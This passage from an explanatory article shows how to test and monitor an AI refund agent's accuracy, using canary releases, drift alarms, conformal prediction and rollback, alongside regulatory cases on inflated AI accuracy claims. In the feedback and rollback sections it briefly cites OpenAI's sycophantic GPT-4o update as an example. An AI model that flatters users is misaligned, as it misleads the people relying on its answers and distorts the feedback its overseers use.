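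When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it put the accuracy on general-purpose content at 53%, and one of its officials compared the product to a coin toss. Both descriptions understate its performance, because the 53.2% in the complaint is the model's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts it caught. If that figure and the 74.5% came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model also correctly cleared about 96% of the human ones, whereas a coin would clear half. The fair comparison, between 98.3% and 74.5%, still shows a very large gap.

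An FTC order made final in August 2025 bars Workado from making claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. The FTC's analysis of the proposed order, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), specifies that the evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". It also describes a requirement to post a statement of that evidence within a day of making a claim. Each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088. The order binds only Workado, but another company that advertised a figure from the wrong kind of test could face a similar complaint.

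A year earlier, Texas had settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) called the company's figures "likely inaccurate" but gave no corrected rate. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces denied wrongdoing and objected that the state's announcement misrepresented the agreement.

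Pieces paid no penalty. Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) reports that if the company advertises such a figure again, it must explain what the figure means and how it was calculated. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the claim. The agreement lasts five years, HIPAA Journal reports.

By the rule of three, Pieces would need about 300,000 checked cases without a severe hallucination to support a rate below one in 100,000. The meaning of that rate also depends on whether it counts single statements or whole summaries. If it counts statements and a summary contains 20 of them, about one summary in 5,000 could contain a severe hallucination. If it counts summaries, fewer than one in 100,000 would.

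US agencies are also working on how companies should produce such figures. Pan and colleagues describe NIST's 2026 draft of the TEVV-Athlon framework, which divides an evaluation into four stages: setting objectives, building tests for the particular context, taking measurements and questioning the evidence. In September 2025 the Food and Drug Administration asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use.

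The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions to state that level and the metrics used to measure it (European Commission, *Article 15*). It sets no minimum percentage. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit checks, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices and lifts. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly.

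The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, because the uses listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page are ones that control access to essential services, such as credit scoring, and a shoe refund isn't an essential service. A very similar agent that decided applications for public benefits could well be covered, and its provider would then have to declare its accuracy.

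## How can reliability be tested and monitored as conditions change?

The shop now has targets for its refund agent and wants to move it to a newer model. The shop must test whether the new version meets the targets before customers depend on it. Afterwards, the shop must monitor the agent, which could stop meeting the targets if the software, the customers or the returns policy changes.

### Later dates and whole sites

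The shop has a year of past requests, and staff have confirmed the correct decision for each one. The usual approach is to test the agent on a random fifth of them and use the rest to write its instructions and adjust its settings. But a random split puts requests from the same week, about the same products, in both groups, so the test can't measure how well the agent handles change.

A temporal holdout sets aside the latest dates instead, so the shop would adjust the agent on requests from January to September and test it on those from October to December. A site holdout sets aside a whole location. If the shop sells in five countries, it can adjust the agent on four and test it on the fifth, repeating this until it has left out each country once. If accuracy is 98% on random cases, 96% on the latest months and between 91% and 97% on the countries left out, the 98% is a good forecast only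 if conditions stay the same.

Holdout tests can reveal only the weaknesses that past changes bring out, and a shop rarely has many sites to hold out. If a shop has five countries to test on and adds a sixth that is no more unusual than the others, there is still a one-in-six chance that the agent will do worse there than in any of the five.

When the shop splits these results by named group, a small group may have only 20 checked cases, so one error moves its score by five percentage points. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) describes a way to improve estimates from such a small sample by adding unchecked cases and combining the outputs of several models. For classifiers built from language models, this method cut the error in the estimated scores by a factor of 2.3, compared with using the checked cases alone. It would probably help less if all the models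 made the same mistake, because their agreement would look like accuracy.

### Rewording, faults and accelerated tests

The shop can also change the test conditions itself. Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy and cap the result at 1. If the agent is right in 97% of cases with customers' own wording and 92% with rewordings, it scores 0.95. Someone has to check that the rewordings keep the meaning, because changing "I bought this in May" to "I bought this in spring" could change the right decision.

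A tester can inject faults by running a program between the agent and its tools that makes some calls fail. If each call has a 20% chance of failing, an agent that makes five calls meets at least one fault in 67% of its runs. The timing of the fault also matters. If the payment system fails before it pays, the agent can safely try again. But if it pays and the confirmation is lost, an agent that tries again will pay the customer twice, and a test that injects only the first kind of fault would miss this.

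Accelerated testing concentrates on conditions that make failures more likely. Pan and colleagues describe three kinds, which the table applies to the refund agent.

| Kind of acceleration | What the shop could do |
|---|---|
| Use rate | Replay a month of requests in one night |
| Input data | Send contradictory dates, missing order numbers and attempts at fraud |
| Environment | Make tools time out, change data formats, overload the server |

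Some failures happen only when two conditions occur together, such as a gift-card order and a payment timeout. Ten conditions that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible combinations, but six well-chosen combinations are enough to test every pair of conditions in all four on/off settings. Those six tests could still miss a failure that happens only when three conditions occur together.

An accelerated test makes hard cases more common than they are in live use, so its failure rate is not the live rate. The test is better for checking what happens after a failure, such as whether the agent detects that a payment's status is uncertain and passes the case to staff.

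### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new version receives live requests, but the shop still sends customers the old version's answers. This tests the new version on this week's requests, including any about products that the past cases left out.

It also saves a lot of grading. If the two versions make the same decision on 9,500 of 10,000 requests, staff need to grade only the other 500 to compare them. Suppose the old version is right in 280 of those, the new one in 190, and neither in 30. The new version makes 90 more errors, which is 0.9 percentage points worse. The 9,500 shared decisions can't affect that difference because the two versions are either both right or both wrong. They do affect each version's error rate, so the shop still needs to grade a random sample of them to estimate it.

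Shadow running can't show how customers react to the new version, because each customer's next message is a reply to the old version. The new version also can't make real payments, so the shop has to give it a simulated payment system, which may behave differently from the real one.

### How large does a canary release need to be?

In a canary release, the shop compares the new version's error rate among a few real customers, p₂, with the old version's, p₁. The number of graded cases needed in each group is about

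n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of 5% significance and 80% power. The test has a 5% chance of finding a difference if the versions are equally good, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the rates really are p₁ and p₂. For rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300.

The agent finishes about 800 cases a day, so a canary with 10% of the traffic yields 80.

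| Old error rate | New error rate | Graded cases per group | Length of canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 750 | 9 days |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 29 days |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 | 97 days |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | 294 days |

Telling a 1% error rate from a 2% error rate requires grading 4,600 cases in all, more than twice the 2,000 that the shop's staff normally check in a month. A one-day canary would reliably detect a rise from a 3% error rate only if the new rate were about 16% or higher. Short canaries are good for finding crashes, delays and very large drops in quality.

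Canary releases can end before the conditions for a fault arise, such as a sale or the end of the month. Anthropic's canary releases missed three faults in 2025. After the problems with Claude Code in 2026, Anthropic said it would add soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before wider release, and gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude less capable.

### Audits after release

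Once everyone has the new version, the most direct check is for staff to grade a random sample of live cases. This detects wrong answers whatever their cause, provided staff recognise them, but it is slow and expensive, and the sample will usually miss rare failures.

The shop can have a language model grade every case and use the staff's grades to correct it:

error rate = grader's rate on all cases + (staff's rate − grader's rate, on the cases both graded)

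If the grader marks 4% of all cases as wrong, and on the shared sample it marks 3.8% while staff mark 2.5%, the estimated error rate is 4% + 2.5% − 3.8% = 2.7%. This method helps more when the grader and staff disagree less often. With a true error rate of 3%, a grader that disagrees with staff on 1% of cases cuts the human grading needed for the same precision by about two-thirds. A grader that disagrees on 10% roughly triples the grading needed, and the shop would do better to ignore that grader or give it less weight.

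*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that a language model agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers only 68% of the time. But in *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) had a model compare answers to science and mathematics questions with the official ones, and it agreed with human judgement in 99% of 1,000 cases. The shop's grader should therefore be given the returns policy and the order record to check answers against.

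Adding more machine-graded cases soon brings little further benefit. *PRECISE* (2026) combined 30 expert-graded search queries with a model's grades. Using 3,000 machine-graded queries gave almost the same result as using 60,000, at 5% of the cost, and the researchers concluded that more expert grading was the better investment. Staff can also choose which cases to grade and correct for the choice, as in the importance sampling described earlier. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) showed that a smaller, cheaper model can choose the cases used to test a large one.

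The shop can't tell from a random audit whether the agent or its customers have changed. To find out, it can send the same few hundred test requests through the live system every day. If accuracy on them falls, something in the software has probably changed, since the requests are the same. If accuracy holds steady while the audit results get worse, the more likely cause is a change in what customers ask.

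User reports are quicker than an audit but give a very misleading average. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a live system whose estimated quality rose from 34% to 83% after the raw feedback was corrected for who had responded. If those figures are shares of good answers, users who got a bad answer were about 9.5 times as likely to leave feedback as users who got a good one. Feedback can also make a system look better than it is, as the approving ratings for the sycophantic GPT-4o did. The shop should investigate a sudden rise in complaints but not use them to calculate accuracy.

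### Alarms for changed inputs

An input-drift alarm compares recent requests with older ones, without grading the system's answers. A common method turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and tests whether the recent embeddings differ from the older ones.

The inputs can change a lot without doing any harm. In December many more customers mention gifts in their messages, but the same policy applies and the agent may be just as accurate. Large samples also make it more likely that a test will detect a change too small to matter. If the share of requests about shoes goes from 20% to 21% between two months of 30,000 requests each, the difference will be statistically significant on a standard test.

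Concept shift causes the opposite problem. If the returns policy changes and nobody updates the agent, customers' messages may stay the same, so the alarm won't go off.

The shop could instead set an alarm on the staff's grades, but repeated testing causes false alarms. A separate test every day at 5% significance has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. A sequential test allows for this by adding up the evidence as it arrives. In a common version, the score starts at zero and changes after each graded case:

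new score = max(0, old score + c)

For detecting a rise in the error rate from 3% to 6%, c is ln(0.06/0.03) = +0.69 for a wrong answer and ln(0.94/0.97) = −0.03 for a right one. With the alarm set at a score of 10.1, false alarms will be at least 24,000 graded cases apart on average, or a year of the shop's audits. If the error rate does rise to 6%, the alarm goes off after about 840 cases, or 12 to 13 days. If a faulty update raises it to 12%, the alarm goes off after about 180 cases, or less than three days.

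These figures assume that errors are independent. Pan and colleagues warn that records from a live stream often depend on one another, so a single misunderstanding that affects 15 similar requests could set off the alarm.

### Can a system's accuracy be estimated without grading?

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a simple way to estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. They called it average thresholded confidence, and it has three steps:

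1. Give every graded case a confidence score, such as the probability the model assigned to its answer.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of graded cases below it equals the error rate on those cases.
3. Estimate live accuracy as the share of ungraded live cases at or above the threshold.

If 30 of 1,000 graded cases are wrong, the threshold goes just above the 30th-lowest score. If 80 of the next 1,000 live cases fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 92%. This works as long as the number of cases below the threshold rises and falls with the number of wrong cases, even if they aren't the same cases.

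That assumption fails when the model is confidently wrong. After the returns policy changes, the agent is as confident as before, so the estimate stays at 97% even if a fifth of the right answers have reversed. Garg and colleagues' method also did worse when live data included new subtypes of familiar categories.

No method that uses only an agent's messages, answers and confidence scores can estimate its accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. For example, two shops could have the same customers and the same agent, but one allows returns for 90 days and the other for 30. The messages, answers and confidence scores would be identical, so the method would give both shops the same estimate. The agent's real accuracy would differ between the shops, so the estimate would be wrong for at least one. Garg and colleagues proved a general version of this result, so every such method relies on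 an assumption about how conditions have changed, whether or not its users state it.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro recently tested the assumption on nine small language models. They set the threshold on some of ten science and mathematics benchmarks and estimated the models' accuracy on the others. The median error was 8 percentage points with the best of 17 confidence signals and 20 with the worst. An estimate with an 8-point error can distinguish a subject where a model is 50% accurate from one where it is 80% accurate, but the error is far too large to show whether the shop's agent has fallen from 97% to 94%. Staff who graded 200 random cases would typically estimate the agent's accuracy to within about 1.2 points.

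The researchers also trained a small classifier to predict answer quality from how uncertain the model was about each word. In real conversations sorted into 11 categories, its predictions closely followed another model's grades for four of the nine models, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.91. For the other five, the correlation was too weak to distinguish from chance, so an operator has to test the method on its own model with graded cases before relying on it. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also advise retraining the classifier whenever settings change, because a new prompt or temperature can change the model's word-level uncertainty without changing the quality of its answers.

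The length of an answer also affects how easily it can be monitored. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) found that, as a measure of confidence, the average probability a model gives to its own words holds up much better on new kinds of question than a classifier trained to recognise hard questions. But in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), every method that needed no graded cases performed close to chance at identifying which long answers were wrong. A refund decision is short, so it is easier to monitor than the explanation that goes with it.

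### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses graded cases to decide which answers to rule out. For the refund agent, the possible decisions might be a full refund, a partial refund or none. The shop takes 999 graded cases and gives each a score of 1 minus the probability the agent assigned to the correct decision. It uses the 900th-lowest score as its cutoff. For a new request, it keeps every decision whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

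The remaining set of decisions will include the correct one at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is, though a poor model leaves more decisions in the set. If only one remains, the agent can act on it, and if there are several, it can pass the case to staff. The 90% is an average over all requests, so the agent could be right less than 90% of the time on the cases it handles alone.

The guarantee requires the graded and live cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all of them are drawn at random from the same source. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to covariate shift by using the same weights as importance sampling, which divide how common a case is in live use by how common it was among the graded cases. The researchers tested this on 1,503 NASA measurements of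 the noise from aircraft wings, repeating the experiment 5,000 times. With a target of 90%, the ordinary method covered the true value 90.2% of the time when conditions stayed the same and 82.2% when the researchers changed the mix of wings and settings. With the correct weights, coverage under the changed mix rose to 90.8%.

Weighting reduces the effective number of cases to (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights). If gift-card orders make up 2% of 1,000 graded cases and 20% of live ones, each gift-card case gets a weight of 10 and every other case about 0.82. The effective number of cases is then about 380.

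The method assumes that the right answer to each request stays the same and that the shop knows the weights. A new returns policy changes the right answers but not the weights, so the sets leave out the correct decision more often than the guarantee allows. If customers start asking about a product that is not in the graded cases, no weight can make up for the missing cases.

Weights are also very hard to estimate for free text, since almost every message is unique. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates them from embeddings instead. The researchers tested 16 open models on six-option questions from 17 subjects, setting the cutoff on one subject and applying it to another, for 272 pairs. With the ordinary method, every model had some pairs with coverage well below the 90% target, and several models missed the target on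 more than half the pairs. The weighted version raised every model's median coverage and made the prediction sets only modestly larger. The researchers also showed that coverage depends on how much the scores change rather than how different the questions look, so drift can be harmless. These were older models answering multiple-choice questions, and the method has yet to achieve the same results on open-ended answers.

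### What should an operator do when an alarm goes off?

The agent abstains, handing a case to staff, when its confidence falls below a threshold, but thresholds often don't carry over to new conditions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set thresholds on one set of questions and applied them to another. In several tests, the thresholds kept the model from answering any questions. That avoids wrong answers, but in the shop it would send all 1,000 requests a day to staff.

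The threshold a system uses to decide when to abstain can also fail while the system keeps answering. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested a signal for whether a model had seen enough of a video to answer a question. On a new benchmark, the signal was right 14% of the time with the old threshold and 87% with one chosen for the new data. Choosing the new threshold required graded cases from the new conditions, so the shop should have staff grade some recent cases before it relies on abstention again.

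A fallback moves the work to another server, another model or a simpler set of rules. Ranganathan and colleagues recorded what ended each of the 156 serious incidents on Microsoft's platform.

| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| No action, or monitoring only | 48% |
| Urgent change to code or settings | 28% |
| More computing capacity | 10% |
| Restart, or moving work to healthy machines | 9% |
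| Sending traffic elsewhere | 4% |
| Deleting the deployment | 1% |

Rerouting and restarting generally ended incidents faster than changing the code. But engineers didn't choose the responses at random, and faults that need new code are probably harder to fix. Nearly half of the incidents ended without any action, so some of the others might have ended anyway. Most of the incidents involved errors or delays, and switching to a second model may help much less with wrong answers, especially if that model has the same outdated policy.

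There is good evidence that rollback, which restores the previous version, works when an update caused the problem. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update that way, and Anthropic reversed two of its three changes to Claude Code. These are before-and-after comparisons, but the companies had also traced the problems to the changes they reversed. Rollback can't help when the outside world has changed. For example, an older version of the refund agent would be even more out of date on the new returns policy. Rollback also doesn't recover money the agent has already paid out.

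Each of these responses is itself a change, so the shop has to test again afterwards. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's instructions, and measures the effect of each line separately. The rules came after the failures, so the published account can't show how well they work, though the broader evaluations did find the 3% drop that the original tests had missed. For the refund agent, the rules might look like this:

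| What changed | What the shop repeats |
|---|---|
| The instructions | All past cases, with rewordings |
| The model | Every test, then shadow running and a canary; new thresholds for abstention |
| The payment system | Fault injection and the refund limits |
| The returns policy | All past cases, after staff have corrected the answers |
| Nothing, but the claim has expired | The latest months' cases; new thresholds for abstention |

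The returns policy needs the most care because changing it also makes some answers in the test set wrong. The old test would pass an agent that still followed the old policy and fail one that correctly followed the new policy.
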